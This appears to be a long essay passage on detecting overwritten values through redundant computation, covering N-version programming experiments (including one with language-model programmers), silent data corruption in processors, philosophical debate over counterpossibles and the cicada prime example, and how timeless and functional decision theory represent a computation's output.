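Accidental faults can hit the checking code too. Oh and colleagues tested EDDI, their method of duplicating instructions, by flipping bits in the machine code of eight programs, so the flips could hit the added instructions and comparisons as easily as the rest. In the unprotected programs, an average of 20% of the flips led to a wrong result without warning. With EDDI, this fell to about 1.5%.

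### Changing every copy

If the program checks `a` in time, the checks don't depend on `a`, and neither the input nor the checking code can be changed, then an overwrite goes unnoticed only if every copy of the result changes to the same wrong value. In the original program, this means overwriting `a` with 43 after line 1 and `b` with 43 after line 3. Values of 43 and 46 would set off the alarm, just as 43 and 42 do.

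Each additional way a program computes an answer requires at least one more change for an overwritten value to go unnoticed. For example, a program might compute 42 as 6 × 7, by repeated addition, as 14 + 28 and as 50 − 8, and compare every pair of results.

| Results changed to 43 | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 |

If *k* of *n* results have changed to the same wrong value, every changed result conflicts with every unchanged one. This makes *k*(*n* − *k*) conflicts, which is zero only if none or all of the results have changed. Changing some but not all of the other results to hide an overwrite can therefore cause more conflicts than the overwrite alone. With four results, changing one causes three conflicts, and changing two causes four.

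A single route may need several changes. Suppose the program keeps the running totals of the repeated addition (0, 7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 42) and checks that each is 7 more than the one before. If the last total becomes 43, it is 8 more than 35. Changing 35 to 36 moves the mismatch back one step. To satisfy the check, all seven totals have to go up by 1, giving 1, 8, 15, 22, 29, 36 and 43. Together with `a`, that makes eight changes. If the program also checks that the first total is 0, no set of totals ending in 43 can pass, because six steps of 7 from 0 give 42. One of the checks would then have to change too.

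Accidental faults are unlikely to go unnoticed when a program computes a value by several routes and compares the results. If each route has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being spoiled, and the faults are independent, the chance of spoiling two given routes is one in a million, and the chance of spoiling three is one in a billion. The chance that the wrong results also match is lower still. But this calculation fails when one cause can spoil several routes at once.

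### Programs that are wrong together

In software, that single cause is often a mistake that several programmers make. Such a mistake isn't an overwrite, because the program's own code produces the wrong value. But if two versions both return 43, a voter can't distinguish a bug from a flipped bit.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all in Pascal and from the same specification. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. The task, from an aerospace company, was to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to produce 241 true-or-false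 results, including the launch decision.

Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that they wouldn't filter out mistakes the programs had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of the 241 results differed.

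Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Even independent programs sometimes fail together by chance. If program *i* fails on a proportion *p*ᵢ of the inputs, the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails are

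*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)].

The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. With the observed failure rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). The actual number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

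About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, all on inputs where the first also failed. But programs with similar mistakes don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round off. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

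Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for several years. They objected that students had written small programs as a class project, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed out that the UCLA study found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 the teams removed before acceptance.

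Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance tests, and that the average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs. They argued that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because quite different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They also criticized the UCLA researchers' own method. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, partly so that the system could compare the versions at more points, and this left the programmers less room to differ. Engineers who want many comparison points therefore have to give up some of the independence that makes the comparisons useful.

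Joseph's objection matters more for detection. Knight and Leveson counted any joint failure, but a voter accepts a wrong result only if the versions make the same error. Two different wrong answers would set off an alarm, but each of the 241 results is either true or false, so two programs that are wrong about the same result must agree. Knight and Leveson report that voting on each result separately gave the same outcome as before.

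A second large experiment supports them. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a group under David Eckhardt at NASA that included Kelly, warns against applying the argument for duplicate hardware to software. Hardware parts tend to wear out independently, but design faults may make programs fail together. The group ran 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs. These programs did not fail independently either.

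Voting can still help, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. In their experiment, single programs failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and groups of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, a group of three would have failed only once or twice per million.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They asked 23 language models for a total of 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language often made no difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

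Most of these failures came from the same geometric mistake. The programs were required to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three. If the given radius were 6, these programs would wrongly answer no and outvote a correct one.

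Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting was best at removing errors found in only one program and could do little about errors that two of the three shared.

Even rare joint failures matter when lives depend on a program. For critical systems in airliners, American regulators accept at most about one failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent when the required failure rate is that low, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to substitute for an experiment.

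### Processors that are wrong twice

Computing a value twice and comparing the results can miss an error caused by a faulty processor, even if the program is correct. A program that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ twice on Facebook's faulty core 59 would get 0 both times instead of 156, so the comparison would not reveal the error. Duplicating instructions works best against a temporary fault, such as a single bit flip, because the fault doesn't affect the second computation, but a permanent defect may affect both.

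*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) describes a case at Google that was even harder to notice. One core made a mistake when encrypting data and the reverse mistake when decrypting it. A program that checked its work by decrypting on that core therefore got the original data back, but decrypting on any other core produced gibberish. The check failed because both steps depended on the same defect, though reversing a computation is normally a good way to check it.

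Engineers call such errors silent data corruption, because the machine returns a wrong result without reporting a fault. Hochschild and colleagues put the number of defective cores at a few per several thousand machines, which is broadly in line with the rate at Facebook. Passing faults have also become a greater threat. Reis and colleagues explain that smaller components, lower voltages and faster clocks improve processors but make them more susceptible to such faults. Running the second computation on another core would expose both defects described here, but it requires extra hardware and moving data between cores.

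### Why a local overwrite can always be hidden

Each of these overwrites is local, and a run that includes it could happen, because logic and arithmetic don't require a machine's parts to agree with one another.

Someone with enough access could also, in principle, hide any local overwrite from all the existing checks. There may be very many checks, including other computers and people with pencil and paper, but the number is finite. Each is physically separate from the value in `a`, so each could be altered without changing multiplication itself. For example, a person doing the calculation by hand might slip and write 43 too.

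However, an overwrite that no existing check detects may still be inconsistent, because an overwrite is consistent only if no possible check could derive a conflicting value. Somebody can always write another program to compute 6 × 7, and it will return 42 unless somebody interferes with it too.

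## Can an arithmetical fact be overwritten consistently?

If a sum or product were different everywhere it was computed, there would be no correct copy to compare it with. Someone might still detect the change by checking it against the rest of arithmetic, since one altered sum seems to be enough to make all numbers equal.

Suppose that 5 + 7 were 13.

- The sum is really 12, so 12 and 13 would be the same number.
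- Taking 12 away from each would leave 0 equal to 1.
- Any number times 0 is 0, so 8 × 0 = 3 × 0. With 1 in place of 0, this becomes 8 × 1 = 3 × 1, so 8 would be 3. The same reasoning works for any two numbers.

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) present this argument in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* in order to answer it. An obvious objection is that its first line still uses the old value of 5 + 7. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has a version that avoids this objection, quoted in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017). If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, because taking 1 from a number in a sum takes 1 from the total. By the same rule, 5 + 5 would be 11, and so on down to 5 + 0, which would be 6. Reducing the 5 in the same way gives 4 + 0 = 5 and eventually 0 + 0 = 1. None of these twelve steps uses the fact that 5 + 7 is 12.

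In classical logic, any contradiction implies every statement, including those outside arithmetic. This is called the principle of explosion. Suppose that 0 is 1 and also that 0 is not 1. An "or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is true, so "0 is 1 or the Moon is made of cheese" is true because 0 is 1. But 0 is not 1, so the other part must be true, and the Moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other statement in place of the one about the Moon.

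### Are all such suppositions trivially true?

A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if this were so, that would be so", and a counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible. On the standard account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, we assess a counterfactual by looking at the possible situations that are most like the actual one, except that the "if" part is true. "If it hadn't snowed, the train wouldn't have been late" is true if the train is on time in all of those situations. But 5 + 7 isn't 13 in any possible situation, so no situation can be a counterexample to a statement that begins "if 5 + 7 were 13", and all such statements count as true, whatever follows.

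Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true. Williamson defends it in *Counterpossibles* and compares these statements to "every golden mountain is a valley", which logicians count as true because there are no golden mountains. His more direct argument starts from the principle that if one thing cannot be true without another, then if the first were true, the second would be too. Something impossible cannot be true at all, so it cannot be true without the Moon being made of cheese. It follows that if the impossible thing were true, the Moon would be made of cheese.

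Mathematicians also rely on counterpossibles when they prove that something is impossible by deriving a contradiction from it. Suppose that 5 were the largest prime. Then 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 + 1 = 121 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3 or 5, so it would have no prime factor smaller than itself and would be prime. But it is larger than 5, so it would not be prime. (In fact 121 is 11 × 11.) The same reasoning works for any supposed largest prime. Williamson thinks that both conclusions should be true on a good theory, and that theories on which the usual laws may fail under an impossible supposition put such proofs at risk.

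Vacuism, the view that every counterpossible is true, would make function-wide overwrites useless for choosing between actions. If an agent's decision function in fact returns "defect", vacuism implies that the agent would get 2 if the function returned "cooperate", but also that it would get nothing and that it would get a million. The agent could not use these statements to compare cooperating with defecting.

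The view also conflicts with ordinary judgment. Daniel Nolan imagines that somebody asks you for 5 + 7 and you answer 11. It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, you would have got the sum wrong, and false that you would have got it right. Williamson replies that the second statement is also true. He argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 0 would be 1, so if you gave 0 right answers, you also gave 1.

According to Williamson, we fail to see this because we follow a rule of thumb. Once we accept that something would happen, we reject the claim that it would not. The rule works whenever the supposition is possible, but we keep using it when the supposition is impossible. Berto and colleagues object that the rule doesn't match people's judgments. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both sound false. Someone following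 the rule would reject one only after accepting the other.

In *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, Torza (2026) argues that Williamson's account of how we judge counterfactuals causes trouble when combined with Williamson's thesis that we can define necessity in terms of counterfactuals.

Berto and colleagues also compare the assumptions behind the two statements about the wrong answer. To conclude that you would have got the sum wrong, we need to assume only that the question was about 5 + 7, that you said 11, and that 11 is not 13. To conclude that you would have got it right, we must also assume that taking 1 from a number in a sum takes 1 from the total. But supposing that 5 + 7 is 13 already means supposing that addition works differently, so it isn't obvious that we should keep this rule. We should keep it in a mathematical proof, where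 Berto and colleagues agree with Williamson about what follows. Elsewhere, what we should keep depends on the context.

### Cicadas and the factors of 13

Baron and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to decide which facts to keep. To assess any counterfactual, they choose which facts to hold fixed, vary the fact in question, and follow the consequences through everything not held fixed. Suppose Suzy threw a rock and broke a bottle. To find out what would have happened if she hadn't, we can hold the past fixed up to just before the throw, remove the throw, and work out what happens to the bottle.

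They think that the argument from 5 + 7 = 13 to 0 = 1 holds too much fixed. They compare it to reasoning about John, who wore a green jacket to a photo shoot. When we suppose that he had worn a blue jacket instead, we let go of the fact that his jacket was green, so we don't conclude that green would be blue. They admit that it is less clear what to let go of in the mathematical case, but they regard this as a harder choice of the same kind.

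Their main example comes from the philosopher Alan Baker. Some North American cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 years and others every 17. According to a well-known explanation, these periods help them avoid predators that also appear at regular intervals. A 14-year cicada would meet a 2-year predator every time it emerged, if the two ever emerged together. A 13-year cicada would meet it only every 26 years, because 13 and 2 have no common factor. Environmental conditions restrict the cicadas to periods between 12 and 18 years, and 13 and 17 are the only primes in that range.

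If the fact that 13 is prime helps explain the cicadas' behaviour, it seems they would have behaved differently if 13 had not been prime. Baron and colleagues want a procedure that gives this result without making every such statement true. They consider several changes to the factors of 12 and 13.

| Supposition | Would the cicadas still have 13-year cycles? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 13 also has the factors 2 and 6 | No | They would meet 2-year and 6-year predators every 13 years |
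| 12 also has the factors 5 and 7 | Yes | A 12-year cycle would be even worse than before |
| 13 also has the factors 19 and 23 | Yes | The environment rules out predators with such long cycles |

The supposition in the top row quickly leads to a contradiction, since 2 × 6 would be both 13 and 12. Baron and colleagues therefore propose varying the fact while holding some of mathematics fixed, and holding less fixed whenever a contradiction results. The process stops at the largest amount of mathematics that can stay fixed without a contradiction. If there are several such amounts, the choice among them depends on the purpose of the question.

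For 13, they replace multiplication with an operation that gives 13 when applied to 2 and 6 and otherwise gives the same answers as multiplication. They call this a "surgical strike" on 13.

The change in arithmetic also has to affect the cicadas' life cycles. Baron and colleagues hold fixed the correspondence between numbers and the years of a life cycle, so that a period of 13 years divides into six periods of two years. They let other correspondences between numbers and the physical world break. Otherwise, the change might alter the law of gravity so that galaxies, and therefore cicadas, never existed.

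They anticipate the worry that removing one contradiction will create others, until little of ordinary arithmetic is left. They reply that we need to remove only the contradictions that matter to the question. When we suppose that Suzy didn't throw the rock, we don't trace the change back through her intentions and her childhood to the Big Bang. In the same way, they say, we can push the remaining contradictions, "the lump in the carpet", away from the area we care about.

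### Two ways to multiply 2, 2 and 3

In *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, Kasirzadeh (2021) argues that the altered operation leads to a contradiction almost immediately. In the argument below, ⊗ is the altered operation.

```
1   2 ⊗ 6 = 13          the supposed change
2   2 ⊗ 3 = 6           as in ordinary multiplication
3   2 ⊗ 2 ⊗ 3 = 13      from 1, with 2 ⊗ 3 in place of 6
4   3 ⊗ 4 = 12          as in ordinary multiplication
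5   2 ⊗ 2 = 4           as in ordinary multiplication
6   2 ⊗ 2 ⊗ 3 = 12      from 4, with 2 ⊗ 2 in place of 4
```

Lines 3 and 6 make 12 equal to 13. Kasirzadeh considers several ways to avoid this and rejects them all. We could forbid replacing a number with something equal to it, but mathematics would lose much of its usefulness. We could remove 12 from the numbers, but counting would break down, and Baron and colleagues mention 12 in describing their own operation. Or we could change 2 ⊗ 3 or 2 ⊗ 2, but this would require further changes until the result was very unlike the mathematics that explains the cicadas.

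Adding brackets shows another way to avoid the contradiction. Line 3 comes from replacing the 6 in 2 ⊗ 6, so it should read 2 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) = 13. Line 6 comes from replacing the 4, so it should read (2 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 = 12. (This also changes the order of the factors in line 4, which is harmless if 6 ⊗ 2 is also 13.) These are different calculations, and they contradict each other only if ⊗ is associative, meaning that grouping makes no difference. Ordinary multiplication is associative, but an altered operation need not be.

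The altered operation is easy to program.

```
multiply(x, y):
    if the inputs are 2 and 6, in either order, return 13
    otherwise return x × y
```

If we multiply 2 by 3 and then multiply the result by 2, the program returns 13. If we multiply 2 by 2 and then multiply the result by 3, it returns 12. The program still computes a function, because it gives one output for each pair of inputs. Since that function exists, the statements that describe it can't contradict one another.

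Kasirzadeh's six lines therefore show that the altered table is incompatible with associativity, not that the table itself is inconsistent. Associativity matters because it provides a second way to calculate the value. In ordinary arithmetic, anyone who doubts that 2 × 6 is 12 can split the 6 into 2 × 3, regroup, and work out 4 × 3 instead. We can keep 13 as the value of 2 × 6 only if we give up associativity, which this check relies on.

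The altered operation loses more than Baron and colleagues suggest. They write that it keeps the theorems of multiplication, apart from the disruption needed to change the factors of 13. Kasirzadeh points out that every whole number greater than 1 is either prime or a product of primes in exactly one way, ignoring order. Under the altered operation, 2, 2 and 3 make both 12 and 13. Much of number theory depends on unique factorisation, so this objection stands even though the contradiction can be avoided.

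We can save both associativity and unique factorisation by changing more of the table. To multiply two numbers, we replace any 12 with 13 and any 13 with 12, multiply as usual, and make the same replacement in the answer. Now 2 times 6 is 13, and so is 3 times 4, so both ways of grouping 2, 2 and 3 give 13. The laws of multiplication survive because the new table is a relabelled copy of the old one. But this takes infinitely many changes, including making 2 times 13 equal 24 and 2 times 12 equal 26.

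In this table 12 is prime, so the cicadas could avoid their predators with a 12-year cycle. In Baron and colleagues' table they could not, because 12 still equals 3 ⊗ 4. The cicadas would lose the 13-year cycle under either table, but what would replace it differs. Neither the supposition that 13 has the factors 2 and 6 nor the rule of holding as much fixed as possible determines which table to use, so the person asking has to choose.

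### Multiplying by adding

Neither table agrees with repeated addition. Adding 2 six times gives 12, however we group a product. In the table with one change, 2 ⊗ 5 is 10, 2 ⊗ 6 is 13 and 2 ⊗ 7 is 14, so the answer rises by 3 and then by 1 instead of by 2 each time.

Changing more products won't help this time. Ordinary multiplication follows from two rules:

- *x* × 0 = 0
- *x* × (*y* + 1) = *x* × *y* + *x*

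The two rules that define multiplication as repeated addition fix every product in turn, starting from 0. As long as addition stays the same, no other multiplication table satisfies both rules, so changing a product requires either giving up repeated addition or changing addition.

Suppose we change addition so that 10 + 2 is 13. But adding 2 is the same as adding 1 twice, and 10 + 1 + 1 is still 12. To avoid this conflict, we have to change the result of adding 1, for instance by making 11 + 1 equal 13. Counting would then go 11, 13, 12, 14. If we also let 12 and 13 trade places in every sum and product, all the laws of arithmetic hold again, without contradiction. Twice 6 is then 13 whether we multiply, add repeatedly or count, and 5 + 7 is 13 too.

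If we say that twice six is 13 and adjust the rest of arithmetic to preserve its laws, "13" is only a new name for the number after eleven. Somebody who put five pebbles next to seven would have the same heap as before and would call its size 13. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that any two systems that satisfy the basic laws of counting, including mathematical induction, have the same structure and can differ only in what they use as numbers. We can therefore relabel twice six and keep the laws, but making it a different number would mean giving up some of them.

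The timing of the cicadas' predators depends on repeated addition, although Baron and colleagues could reply that the addition doesn't matter to the cicadas. A predator that emerges every two years appears in years 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The altered table puts its sixth appearance in year 13, but adding up the intervals puts it in year 12. The cicadas' safety depends on which year is right. If the years have to fit the altered table, as Baron and colleagues propose, one of the first six intervals must last three years, and the supposition doesn't specify which. The same difficulty arose with 6 × 7 = 43, when one of six additions had to contribute an extra 1.

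In *A Scheme Foiled*, a critique of a later theory by Baron, Povich suggests that we might make physical sense of such cases by supposing that whole years appear or disappear at certain times, or that an extra object turns up whenever somebody puts two pairs together. This would be physically impossible but mathematically possible, because two and two would still be four and the fifth object would be an addition. An extra year of this kind is more like a flipped bit than a change in arithmetic.

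### Is it still the number 13?

In *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, Tump (2021) argues that we are no longer talking about 13 if the altered operation gives up laws that multiplication obeys. The proposal changes the structure of the numbers, so the statement about the cicadas is no longer about the natural numbers, and its two halves become hard to connect.

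Fraser (2026), in *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation*, presents a dilemma about supposing that 13 has different factors. If we are imagining a different number in a different structure, we learn nothing about what depends on 13. If we are still imagining 13, something other than its mathematical properties must make it 13, and Fraser cannot see what that could be.

Baron and colleagues had already answered a similar worry, that anyone who supposes 17 is composite is really supposing that the word "17" refers to something else. We can suppose that Malcolm Turnbull never became prime minister of Australia without supposing that his name belonged to somebody else. We may recognise him in the imagined situation by his other characteristics, or stipulate that we are talking about him. Likewise, a composite 17 would still come between 16 and 18 and be the number of the Star in a tarot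 deck.

They also point to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that nobody had proved when they wrote. For more than a century, mathematicians had worked out what would follow if it were true and if it were false. One of these suppositions was impossible all along, yet both were about the hypothesis itself, not the meaning of its name.

This is a good reply to the claim that we can only be changing words, but it is less successful against Tump and Fraser. Mathematicians who supposed the Riemann hypothesis false kept every law of arithmetic and looked for a contradiction, whereas Baron and colleagues have to drop laws to avoid one. Also, a number's place between 16 and 18 identifies it only if counting and addition stay the same, and then repeated addition still gives the old products.

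Even if the altered 13 is the same number, there may be many ways to alter it. Kasirzadeh asks why we should give it the extra factors 2 and 6 rather than make 1 its only factor. 13 would then not be prime, since a prime has two factors, but a 13-year cycle would avoid predators at least as well as before. The cicadas would keep their 13-year cycles, so the claim that they wouldn't have them if 13 weren't prime would be false. Kasirzadeh suspects that Baron and colleagues chose their altered operation because it gives the answer they wanted.

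They acknowledge part of this. They assume that the statement about the cicadas is true, ask what we would have to hold fixed to get that result, and leave it to others to argue that it is true. Fraser objects that stipulation can't show that one thing depends on another. Suppose your shoes and your shirt are both red. If we stipulate that they always match, then your shoes would be blue if your shirt were, but the colour of your shoes doesn't depend on your shirt.

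In a later paper (2020), Baron and colleagues say more about what to hold fixed. As Kasirzadeh describes it, we should keep the general principles on which a mathematical fact depends and let the facts that depend on it change. Kasirzadeh replies that the six-line argument uses only 2, 3, 4 and their small products, which come before 12 and 13 in the construction of the numbers. The new rule also makes it harder to reject the argument by giving up associativity, since a law about all products is the sort of general principle we should keep under that rule.

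One could also keep the laws and accept the contradiction, using a logic that rejects the principle of explosion. Baron and colleagues mention such logics but prefer to avoid contradictions where they can. Kasirzadeh doubts that these logics would help, because a logic that allows some contradictions might not allow the one that makes 13 both prime and not prime. Someone would have to show that this contradiction is harmless.

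Kasirzadeh gives the example of early calculus, which treated a tiny quantity *e* as both zero and not zero. To find how fast *x*² grows, mathematicians computed

((*x* + *e*)² − *x*²) / *e* = 2*x* + *e*,

which requires that *e* is not 0, and then set *e* to 0 to get 2*x*. They got correct results because they were careful about when to use each assumption. This doesn't show that we could reason safely from any contradiction we like. It is also unclear what else would be true in a situation where basic mathematical laws fail, and so what the cicadas would do there.

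Lange (2021), in *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, assumes that suppositions about altered mathematics can make sense but argues that they still fail to explain why theorems are true. Fraser, who discusses both Baron and colleagues' proposal and Kasirzadeh's objections, considers the wider dispute about such suppositions far from resolved. Fraser also grants that mathematicians may need a way to handle them, even if nobody has a good one yet.

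### Routes that cannot be switched off

Baron and colleagues also present the cicada explanation as a set of equations, like those for the gas grill. One variable stands for the statement that 13 and 17 share no factor with 2 or 3 except 1. It is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false, and it depends on three other variables: whether 13 is prime, whether 17 is prime, and whether a general rule about the factors of primes holds. To suppose that the statement is false, they set its variable to 0 and remove its equation, while the other three variables stay at 1. They stress that they would treat a variable for the presence of a 2-year predator the same way.

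This works as a calculation with 0s and 1s. But in the firing squad, the equation we removed connected the captain's signal to Bob's shot, and that connection can fail because Bob might disobey. The equation here stands for a deduction. If 13 is prime, its only factors are 1 and 13, so the only factor it shares with 2 is 1. Anyone who knows what "prime" means can still draw that conclusion after we remove the equation from the model.

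An altered product differs from a faulty machine in the same way. Someone with enough access could change every part of a machine that computes or checks a value, but there are infinitely many ways to calculate 2 × 6. Besides regrouping and repeated addition, one can work out 2 × 7 − 2, 2 × 8 − 4, 2 × 9 − 6 and so on, and every calculation gives 12. Even the altered table of Baron and colleagues gives the usual values for 2 × 7, 2 × 8 and 2 × 9. We can decide not to use the law that connects these products with 2 × 6, but the law still holds, and anyone who uses it will find that 13 is wrong.

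## What if other programs recompute the function whose output is supposed to differ?

An agent that supposes a different output for its decision function faces the same difficulty as someone who supposes that 2 × 6 is 13, because other processes can work out the true answer. The predictor in Newcomb's problem and the twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma both do this. Some decision theorists let these other results change along with the agent's own, which requires a way to represent one output shared by several physical processes.

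### Giving a computation its own node

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) develops such a representation for a predecessor of FDT by extending causal graphs, which are diagrams with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. The equations for the gas grill and the firing squad describe causal graphs.

Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that will both compute 678 × 987 at the same moment. You have inspected every transistor and know that both will multiply correctly, but you haven't done the multiplication yourself. Somebody tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each number a 50% chance. You might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, or for the same bet on either number on Neptune. But you wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *and* Neptune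 shows 669,168, because the chance of that is close to zero, not 25% as it would be for two coin flips.

An ordinary causal graph gets this wrong. In such a graph, two variables that don't affect each other can be correlated only through a common cause, and the correlation should vanish once you know everything about that cause. The factory that built both calculators is a common cause, but you already know the exact state of each machine. The graph therefore implies that seeing one screen won't help you predict the other, but in fact you can predict it with certainty.

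Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of the abstract computation 678 × 987, with arrows to both screens. We can't observe this node directly, so we learn its value only from something that does the calculation, such as a screen or a person with a pencil. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's post outlining the same theory, adds a case with three calculators. If two of them show 56,088 for 123 × 456 and the third shows 56,086, we treat all three screens as evidence about the node, much as a voter treats three copies of a value. The node represents our uncertainty about a calculation, which behaves in the graph like uncertainty about a cause. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that numbers exist somewhere and act on the circuits.

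A decision can have such a node too. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy, puts the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. At 8 a.m. Andy chooses between taking the opaque box alone (one-boxing) and taking both (two-boxing). If "output" is the result of Andy's decision computation, the graph amounts to four equations:

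- copy's choice = output
- Andy's choice = output
- opaque box = $1,000,000 if the copy one-boxes, otherwise $0
- payoff = opaque box, plus $1,000 if Andy two-boxes

A causal decision theorist intervenes on Andy's choice, which removes the second equation and leaves the copy's choice as it was. In Yudkowsky's theory, as in FDT, the agent intervenes on the function's output instead. Setting the output to "both boxes" changes both the copy's choice and Andy's, so the opaque box is empty and the payoff is $1,000. Setting it to "one box" gives $1,000,000.

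Yudkowsky finds it odd that causal decision theorists use one graph for other people and another for themselves. A causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games readily predicts that the next one-boxer will find a million dollars. When the theorist plays, they cut the connection between choice and prediction, but only for their own choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT's rule in the notation of causal interventions. Let *P* be the agent's probabilities, *G* its graph and *V* the value of the outcome. The agent should take the action *a* that maximises

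E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*) = *a*)],

which is the expected value of the outcome after an intervention that sets the output node to *a*. The node represents the result of the very calculation that the agent is carrying out. This is not a vicious circle, because the agent can set the node to each action in turn without knowing its true value.

### What should change along with the output?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. The systems need no shared history. Humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could each discover arithmetic and build calculators, and the calculators would still agree.

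Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, the scribe would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence doesn't count as dependence, however. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

In the imaginary world of the well-known smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. The lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision, so FDT's graph has an arrow from the agent's output to smoking but none from that output to cancer. An agent who enjoys smoking should therefore smoke, since the choice doesn't affect whether they get cancer.

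Yudkowsky and Soares require an agent that imagines taking a different action to also imagine changes in "all and only those things" that subjunctively depend on its output. This overwrites the function's output everywhere it is computed, so the agent's output still matches its twin's, but leaves everything else unchanged, including the lesion, the $1,000 in the transparent box and presumably the rest of arithmetic.

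They don't explain how an agent could meet this requirement. Their formula takes a finished graph as input, and they describe finding such graphs as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Judea Pearl has explained how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

### Two obstacles to drawing the graph

Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent would first have to recognise its own algorithm elsewhere in the world. A detailed description of the world lists transistors or particles, not algorithms. Even if the agent had the other program's code, it might not recognise its own algorithm there if somebody had written the program in another language or deliberately scrambled it.

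A predictor might not run the agent's program in any language. Yudkowsky recalls how the mathematician Gauss was told by his schoolteacher to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5050 (the numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101) and never did the additions the teacher expected. Similarly, a predictor might work out Andy's choice from a simplified model that leaves out the colour of the walls. Yudkowsky suggests that when a reasoner can prove that two computations return the same answer, the computations may as well share a node.

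This rule covers a predictor that provably matches the agent, but it could cover too much. Anyone who has worked out 6 × 7 and 50 − 8 can prove that they give the same number, and that a program that only prints 42 gives it too. If all three share a node, setting 6 × 7 to 43 also changes the printing program's output, although that program does no arithmetic. The rule seems to work as intended only while the reasoner can prove that two answers match without knowing what they are.

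Soares and Fallenstein's other obstacle is that changing one node may affect algorithms that never refer to it. They start with a manageable case, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph needs an arrow to the opponent's action from the agent's output, and another from a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses that output. With their payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate.

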